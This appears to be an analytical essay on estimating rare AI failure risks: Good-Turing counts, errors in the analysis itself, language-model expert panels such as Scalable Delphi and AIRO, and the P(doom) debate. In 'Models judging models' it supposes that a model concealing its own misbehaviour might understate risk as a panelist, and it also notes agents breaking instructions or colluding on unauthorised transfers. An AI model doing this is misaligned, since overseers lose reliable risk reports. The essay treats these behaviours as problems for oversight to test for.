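A company can measure this neglect on its own panel by hiding a few branches from a random half of the experts. If "all other" rises by only a sixth of what it should, the company knows not to trust the panel's figure for that category. It can also draw up the list more systematically. In a method Jackson and colleagues describe, it would start from what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and consider how each could cause harm through competence as well as incompetence. For the payment agent, "can contact suppliers" would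 be on the list even if nobody had thought of a way for it to go wrong.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Incident records provide a check on "all other" that doesn't rely on anyone's imagination. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. An analyst sorts all past incidents into kinds and counts the kinds that have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly that count divided by the total number of incidents. If the payment company has recorded 400 incidents and 12 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%.

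This works because each incident in the file can be compared with the other 399. For 12 of the 400 incidents, the rest of the file contains no other incident of the same kind. Each of those 12 would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 399, so about 3% of incidents are surprises.

If the 400 incidents came from ten million transactions, a new kind of failure should turn up about once in 830,000 transactions. This rate includes failures that experts have imagined but that haven't happened yet, so the rate for failures no one has imagined is lower. The rate also doesn't measure how serious the next new kind of failure will be, which might be anything from a misspelt reference to the loss of a customer's savings.

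The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents, so the staff need to set the categories before they count. If they treat each supplier's misread invoices as a separate kind of failure, many more kinds will be seen only once, and the estimate will rise.

The method's main assumption is that the next incident comes from the same source as the last 400. That assumption fails when the model changes or the agent is put to a new use. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so even a complete record of GPT-5's mistakes would not have included it. If the agent starts running payrolls, it will have to handle tax codes, pay dates and unpaid leave, and 400 incidents with invoices are almost no help in predicting how it will fail with those.

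The company can at least find out quickly that the assumption has failed. If the 3% rate still holds, it should expect one or two new kinds of failure among the first 50 incidents after an update. Six or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so seeing that many would be a good reason to bring back the old model while the engineers investigate.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

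The list of failures isn't the only thing that can be incomplete. Suppose the company's analysts finish their work and put the chance that a faulty update costs customers $100 million next year at one in a million. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, a figure like this is really the probability of the disaster if the analysis is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound analysis, the whole probability is

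P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. If the analysts refined their model until it gave one in a billion, but the chance of a mistake stayed at 1%, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

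*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose the physics behind that figure had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong and, if it was wrong, the chance of a disaster was also one in a trillion. The risk would then be 1 in 10^24, which is still negligible but ten thousand trillion times the stated figure.

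When the stated risk is one in a million, allowing for mistakes in the estimate nearly always raises it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as well have made the risk look too high, and allowing for mistakes would hardly change a stated risk of 10%.

A second analysis helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each has a 1% chance of error, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the total probability of failure falls to 1.1 in a million. But if both teams wrongly assume that the safeguards fail independently, both analyses will be wrong, and the second will add very little.

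To judge that 1%, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built on it and the calculations, and they collect some error rates. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, the figure would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, and many copying errors make no difference to the conclusion, so 1% is a defensible guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the final answer wrong by nearly as much.

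The people who did the analysis are unlikely to make this guess well, because experts' ranges often turn out too narrow. It is better for the company to count how many of its past safety analyses contained a mistake that changed the conclusion. It can also plant errors in a new analysis, as SaferAI did with its twelve probabilities, and count how many the reviewers find.

The other guess, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong, has no such record. If a flawed analysis provides no information, the company should fall back on its earlier beliefs, which may be the five estimates ranging from one in a million to one in ten. Using their median, 1 in 10,000, gives a total risk of about 2 in a million, while using their arithmetic mean, 2%, gives about 200 in a million. The analysts' estimate of one in a million makes up half of the first total and almost none of the second.

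## Language models as panel members

A second analysis helps most when different people do it, but few people are qualified. Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger being modelled, and SaferAI had nine scenarios to fill in. Some organisers have therefore started putting the questions to language models.

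### How Scalable Delphi works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give language models every role in a Delphi study except writing the question:

1. The organisers write a briefing with the question, the assumptions and the evidence.
2. Five copies of a model receive it, each with instructions to answer as a different specialist. For cyberattacks, these "personas" include a malware analyst, a network defender and a compliance officer.
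3. Each copy gives a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the other answers.
4. Another copy acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for going higher or lower.
5. The five copies read the summary and then revise or keep their estimates.
6. A program takes the mean of the final estimates, or the median if the quantity is very skewed. If the copies gave full distributions, it averages those with equal weights.

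Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, whereas the human version took weeks or months. Organisers can therefore change one assumption and run the whole study again.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody can check the panel's answers to the target questions, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on related questions with known answers. They used three benchmarks that measure how well AI agents find or exploit security flaws. Each time, they hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores and a description of each agent, and asked for the missing score. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

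| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlation overstates the panel's skill, because agents on that benchmark fix many flaws but detect very few, and a panel can score well just by knowing which kind of task is easier. Within each kind of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

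When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their skill. The correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. We would expect a negative correlation from a panel whose estimates are near the average, because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the rest. Giving the panels the agents' names restored most of the skill.

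Some Cybench scores were public before the models' training ended, so the models might have memorised them. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the scores with no other information, the errors were about three to four times as large.

The panellists' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, but a company estimating a rare failure needs a range it can rely on.

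### Why rare failures are harder than benchmark scores

An average error of five percentage points is good when the scores run from 0% to 90%. If the payment agent's true failure rate is one in a million, an estimate of 5% is also off by about five points, but it is 50,000 times too high. Each score on two of the benchmarks is based on just 40 tasks, so the lowest possible score above zero is 2.5%. These tests can't show whether a panel could tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

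The panels also had information that the payment company couldn't give them. They were given the scores of up to 22 other agents on the same tasks, and could infer from the agents' names which were likely to be strong. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond the scores it had been given. A new payment agent has no published reputation, and there are no similar agents with known failure rates to compare it with.

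A fairer test would use seed questions from the company's own payment records, which won't be in any model's training data. Language models can also answer far more seed questions than people can. Separating a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 takes 2,100 questions. Five simulated panellists could answer them for about $800 to $1,700 at the cost per answer in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests, but finding that many unrelated questions would be hard.

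### Comparison with three human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two groups of experts had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of the more worried group's, and Opus 4.1's were higher than that group's. SaferAI's own simulated experts had also matched one of the two groups, apparently the less worried one, since SaferAI's paper on the ransomware study describes them as consistent with "more conservative human experts". Matching one group is weak evidence of accuracy, because any estimate between two groups 16.6 points apart is within 8.3 points of one of them.

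In the ransomware study, the models stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. These are the median estimates for attackers with the most capable AI in the study:

| Who answered | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
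| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Their written reasons don't explain why, because both include the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement.

One question in this study could be read in two ways. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts took the question to be about the $550,000, as intended. In each model's panel, four of the five copies started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth copy in the Opus 4.1 panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary mentioned one unusually high estimate, that copy cut its answer to $275,000, closer to the other copies' mistaken figure. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, every copy started within 6% of $550,000.

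The third study was the 2019 elicitation on ice sheets. For 2050 with high warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The study appeared before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data, but the models evidently didn't just repeat them. Adding measurements made after 2018 to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%.

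### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five personas, to simulate experts for the eight scenarios that its human experts didn't estimate. To check how far it could trust the results, it also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 55% lower, the total damage is about one-eleventh as large. In SaferAI's comparison, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

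Murray and colleagues describe the simulated experts as "more pessimistic" about how useful AI would be to criminals, which makes the estimated risk lower. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also found that models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. Neither study shows whether the models or the experts were right, since experts may exaggerate the dangers they work on.

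Some of the simulated answers were wrong whatever the true risk. In a few cases, the models estimated that attackers would gain less from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said that it could also solve all the easier ones.

In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers even implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. One reason given was that unreliable tools slow down skilled attackers. But SaferAI's researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the figures they started from, which included a small chance of very large losses. Narrowing the range removes most of that chance and lowers the average, even if the best guess stays the same. This would be a serious flaw in a panel on rare failures, where the small chance of a very large loss matters most.

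### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It may depend on claims about the future, for example that a developer would take a dangerous model offline within a day. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of language models to assign probabilities to doubts about such claims.

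The panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, with assigned roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds. This weighting favors consistent copies, even when a good argument should have changed their answers.

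On 100 Metaculus questions with known answers, the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's forecasters and was better calibrated. But avoiding extremes is a handicap in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument with only seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. At 97% confidence in each, confidence in the whole drops to 81%. Each part therefore allows only about 0.7 percentage points of doubt, but the panel's answers can vary by several points and still count as consensus. A newer model would probably forecast better, but the organisers would also need a much stricter rule for consensus.

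### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The most ambitious use of model panels so far is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) on 11 September. Each week, AIRO asks four models for the probability of various catastrophes and takes the unweighted median of their answers. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and submits its forecasts with short reasons and its main sources.

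AIRO's forecasts of 10 September put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The table compares these forecasts with answers to similar questions from LEAP and the 2022 tournament. The tournament figures come from Hadshar.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
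| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median implies that the other two were between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the rest. AIRO chooses its models by their scores on a capabilities index, so a new model will replace an old one when it scores higher. If the headline figure changes in the week of a replacement, the cause may be the new model rather than news about the risk. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would separate these two causes.

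AIRO also asks the models how their forecasts depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that the best score on the index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

### What parity with superforecasters shows

The institute bases its case for trusting these forecasts largely on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting skill. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases on subjects such as prices and armed conflicts. The answers are unknown when the models forecast, so the models can't have memorised them.

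In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. It planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

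Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the human forecasters worked alone and under severe time pressure. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but both points are reasonable.

Some models copy the market's forecast when the prompt includes it, which can give them a good score on the market questions without any judgement. Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they received. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. AI catastrophes have no comparable market price or long run of data.

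Even if the parity is real, it supports AIRO's 6% only weakly. The systems the institute names came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, not from the two companies whose models AIRO uses (although Cassi's system combines several models, which may include theirs). More importantly, in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their estimates of long-run risk. If a model matches superforecasters on next month's prices, its estimates of catastrophic risk deserve about as much trust as theirs, and their 2022 estimate for 2050 was an eighth of AIRO's.

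### Copies and echoes

Models that learned from much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes, and giving them different personas does little to prevent this. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A company that treated the final spread within one panel as its uncertainty would be far too confident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

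Human experts also read the same papers, so the difference is partly one of degree. But recruiting more people usually adds some new information, while a fiftieth copy of one model adds hardly any. If the errors of AIRO's four models have a correlation of 0.8, the four together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Organisers can at least estimate that correlation by asking the models thousands of ordinary questions, which they could never do with a human panel.

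A model may also repeat estimates that people have already published. AIRO's figures are very close to those of the AI experts in 2022, which have been on the web for years. That could be a coincidence, and reading earlier forecasts is sensible research for a model, as it would be for a person. AIRO's 2050 figure is also three times that of the LEAP experts, so the models were not simply copying the latest survey. But someone who averages AIRO's forecast with the 2022 experts' may count the same opinion twice. Blocking the published forecasts from the models' web searches would show how much the models rely on finding them online, though not how much they learned from them in training.

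### Models judging models

Asking AI systems about the risks of AI is circular. Suppose the payment company's panel runs on the same model as its agent. If that model can't tell a good forgery from a real invoice, it will probably also underestimate how often forgeries fool the agent. More worryingly, a model that hides its own misbehaviour might also understate the risk when used as a panel member.

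The evidence so far doesn't show a consistent bias towards low risk estimates. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than people, but AIRO's models gave higher ones than LEAP's experts. In the benchmark tests, Opus 4.1 estimated the scores of many agents built on Claude models, and a large bias in their favour would have raised its average error. However, those scores measure what an agent can do, and a model could estimate them well but still be wrong about how often a similar model will break a rule.

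People who work for AI companies have a conflict of interest too, and organisers usually deal with it by inviting outsiders. They can similarly draw language models from several developers. They can also test for the bias by asking each model to estimate how often several payment agents break their instructions, including one built on that model, and comparing the estimates with measured rates. A model that is accurate about the other agents but gives a rate ten times too low for the one built on it shouldn't be on that panel.

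### Whether officials would accept the answer

Barrett and colleagues argue that model panels can be more transparent and reproducible than human ones, because anyone with the prompts can run them again. A regulator may reasonably reply that being repeatable doesn't make an answer right. The written reasons can also leave out what matters. In the ransom example, the copies of Opus 4.1 that started from $165,000 mentioned that figure only in their reasoning traces, the text a model generates before it answers, and not in the reasons they submitted. An official might not see those traces. Officials can question a human expert, who also has a reputation to lose.

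Officials would probably accept model panels more readily as preparation for human ones. The payment company could run its questions through models from several developers a week before its experts meet. If the models' answers reflect two readings of a question, the organisers can reword it. If the models' estimates for a step differ by a factor of 19, the experts can spend more time on that step.

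## Whether experts should give a single probability

The public usually hears a panel's answer as one percentage, which people can easily repeat without the evidence behind it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote.

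Within days, articles were misreporting Hubinger's estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, printed the full post, but the headline dropped "more than" and the opening sentence added a condition about safeguards that Hubinger hadn't written. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then misstated the deadline as 2030.

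Hubinger said his estimate was a personal belief. Organisers of an elicitation would have told him what to assume about safeguards, asked for a lowest and highest value, recorded his reasons and put the same question to other people. According to GDN Online, he didn't explain how AI might wipe out humanity. Journalists have also compared his estimate with others that don't all concern the same event. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

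Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when someone with Hubinger's job title says "10%", most non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate. Shendruk similarly complains that readers have to trust the source instead of the method. An elicitation supplies a method, but it can't make up for evidence that all the experts lack.

### The case against a number

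Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind companies using such forecasts privately, but they object to governments basing policy on them. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is itself justified. A forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past cases, a theory or a record of accuracy, but they think all three fail.

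Car insurers have plenty of similar past cases, so their risk estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which data they use. To estimate AI risk, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can help us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of similar cases. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But this is one success, chosen afterwards, and there were many past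 invasions to compare it with. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of similar cases a matter of degree. Experts estimating the payment agent's risk of duplicate payments are close to the insurer's position, but they are much further from it when estimating the risk that two agents agree on an unauthorised transfer.

Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate roughly how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. (The method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from common failures to rare ones, is similar in spirit but works only for a behaviour that someone has already named.)

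Scott Alexander replies in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people do know relevant things. For example, most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He argues that a probability is the clearest way to report what someone concludes from such considerations. That seems right, but well-informed people give very different estimates. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

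Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could use a forecaster's record to detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

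This is too pessimistic, because they give the two forecasters different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 140,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,400 are enough. However, skill at forecasting 1,400 other rare events might not carry over to human extinction. The third premise therefore holds for extinction, but much less firmly for the payment agent.

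### What a decision implies

Experts who decline to give a probability still make judgements about likelihood. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Words also hide disagreement, since one person may use "unlikely" to mean 5% and another to mean 25%. Hubinger's numerical estimate gave critics much more to dispute than "a serious risk" would have.

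A decision about a risk shows only whether someone is treating its probability as above or below some threshold. If a safeguard costs $10,000 a year and would prevent a $100 million loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of that loss is above 1 in 10,000. This break-even probability is the yearly cost divided by the loss prevented. A company that turns the safeguard down is acting as if the chance is lower, but it would make the same choice whether it thought the chance was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 million.

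Suppose the experts will say only that the chance of a faulty update costing customers $100 million next year is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $100 and $100,000. Each safeguard in the table is assumed to remove the risk entirely.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Does the range settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a spending cap already in the software | $50 | 1 in 2 million | Yes, do it |
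| Try each update on a few customers first | $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Have staff check every large payment | $1 million | 1 in 100 | Yes, don't |

If a $100 million loss would bankrupt the company, it might treat the loss as equivalent to $500 million. The break-even probabilities would then all be one-fifth as large, but the answers in the table would stay the same.

For the middle safeguard, someone has to judge how likely each value in the range is. If the experts spread their belief evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 1 in 7,000 and the company should pay. The midpoint on that scale, 1 in 32,000, would suggest not paying, but the average is the right figure for expected loss. A different spread of belief would change that average, so the organisers can tell the experts the break-even point and ask what evidence would put the risk clearly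 above or below it. They should do this after collecting the private estimates, so that the break-even point doesn't anchor them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. These policies resemble the spending cap, but the ones people argue about most are expensive. The stakes also make the break-even probability for extinction extremely low. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any doubt.

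A single probability of doom also doesn't show whether a policy would reduce it. A reader of their essay gives the example of an asteroid that everyone expects us to deflect. The chance of extinction is then close to zero, but that's no reason to cancel the deflection. A panel should estimate the risk with and without each proposed safeguard.

### Intervals, bounds and rankings

The range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 could be a 90% range for a failure rate, which organisers can score if they later learn the rate. It could also be a set of probabilities among which the expert declines to choose. Giving such a set is more honest when the expert has no basis for choosing, but it leaves the middle row of the table undecided.

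An upper bound is enough when even the worst case is tolerable. The 100,000 clean tests suggested at most 300 failures a year. If each failure cost at most $200, the company would lose no more than $60,000 a year, which it could accept without knowing the true rate. If a failure could cost $100 million, the same bound would be almost useless.

Experts may also be able to rank failure modes without giving numbers. The company can use the ranking to decide which to investigate first, but not to decide whether the agent is safe enough to launch. The experts need to know whether to rank by frequency or by size of loss, because forged invoices are the most frequent problem in the payment agent's tree, but faulty updates cause larger losses.

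Sometimes a description matters more than any of these. Harford (2026, *The problem with P(doom)*) recalls a computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. The firm sold mainframes, and much of the demand went to smaller machines. A payment company could similarly estimate its total risk correctly and still guard against the wrong failure.

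### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the fraction of the sides you have seen that have a star.

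Lohn turns this into three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it won't, and I for ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). Suppose two engineers each give the payment agent a 25% chance of a serious failure. One has studied everything relevant and answers C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0. The other has seen almost nothing and answers C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The second answer is a reason to gather evidence before acting, which the 25% estimate alone would not show.

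Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to convey how much evidence it is based on, because anyone who wants to know can ask. Their positions are close in practice, since Lohn proposes asking every time.

How experts assign the rest of their confidence can greatly change a combined estimate. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on how the organisers treat contradictions between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what remains, which gives 4.2%. Yager's rule counts contradictions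 as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

Lohn acknowledges that such rules can produce paradoxes. Suppose two investigators are looking into a missing payment. One is 99% sure that an update caused the problem, the other is 99% sure that the bank did, and each gives forgery the remaining 1%. When Dempster's rule combines these estimates, forgery becomes certain, because it is the only cause that neither investigator excludes. The probability formula has a similar flaw. If an expert has slight evidence of a failure and none against it (0.15 for, 0 against and 0.85 uncommitted), the formula gives a 100% probability of failure.

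For rare failures, the gap between Belief and Plausibility will rarely settle a decision. To give a Plausibility below 1 in 10,000, an expert would have to be more than 99.99% certain that the failure won't happen. Seed questions also can't test these numbers as directly as probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and the two extra questions are worth asking for that reason, whichever formula the organisers use.

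### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to be less than about one in a billion per flight hour, a limit that applies to each condition rather than to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit was derived from accident rates. Aircraft systems supposedly caused a tenth of accidents, or about four per 10 million flight hours, and the target became less than one per 10 million. Dividing that target by an assumed 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gives one in a billion.

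The limit therefore came from an accident record and some round numbers. The training company Sassofia (2024) summarises European guidance in which the probability ranges are "aids to engineering judgment". Engineers can support such a low figure by combining rates they have measured. If two independent controls each fail once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A panel's unaided judgement can't support such a figure, because there is no evidence that experts can tell one in a million from one in a billion.

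Aviation also relies on design. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. The payment company could similarly have the bank enforce a daily limit that the agent can't change. The experts would then judge whether the limit is independent of the agent instead of guessing how often the agent will fail. They can partly check that independence by inspecting the limit.

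Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares Hubinger's post to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Axios explains that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But in aviation, such uncertainty is a reason to withhold approval, because the manufacturer has to show that failure is improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the acceptable limit, the aviation rule stops the product and Narayanan and Kapoor's rule lets it through, so much of the dispute is about who has the burden of proof.

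### Who answers and what their employers gain

A careful method can't correct for people who never joined the panel. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Refusals can skew the panel further. Suppose organisers invite 100 experts, half of whom put a risk at 10% and half at 0.1%. If 60% of the worried experts accept but only 20% of the others do, the panel has 30 worried members and 10 unworried ones. The mean rises from about 5% to 7.5%, and the median becomes 10%. Organisers should publish how many people declined and from which fields and employers, and ask those who declined for at least a rough estimate.

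Employers' interests are harder to judge. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, told the BBC that some of the September warnings could be marketing, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that investors found talk of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the researcher's post might complicate Anthropic's share sale.

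In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that people with no such interest are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning. These examples are good evidence that the worry is sincere, but they don't show that 10% is accurate, because academics and company staff may share a bias.

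Employees may also understate what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press but express them privately. Code names would help them speak freely, but the organisers should still publish each person's type of employer. On the payment panel, the agent's developers may want a low estimate so that they can launch, while an insurer may want a high one to justify its premium. Both know things the other panellists don't, so the company should include them but report their answers separately. If the developers say 1 in a million and the outsiders say 1 in 1,000, a pooled figure would hide the disagreement.

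Publishing experts' reasons matters as much as whether they give a single probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the 2022 tournament's numbers but praise its transparency, and they used the participants' published reasons to criticize it. One of these reasons was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would have had far less to examine if the tournament had published only a median of 3%.
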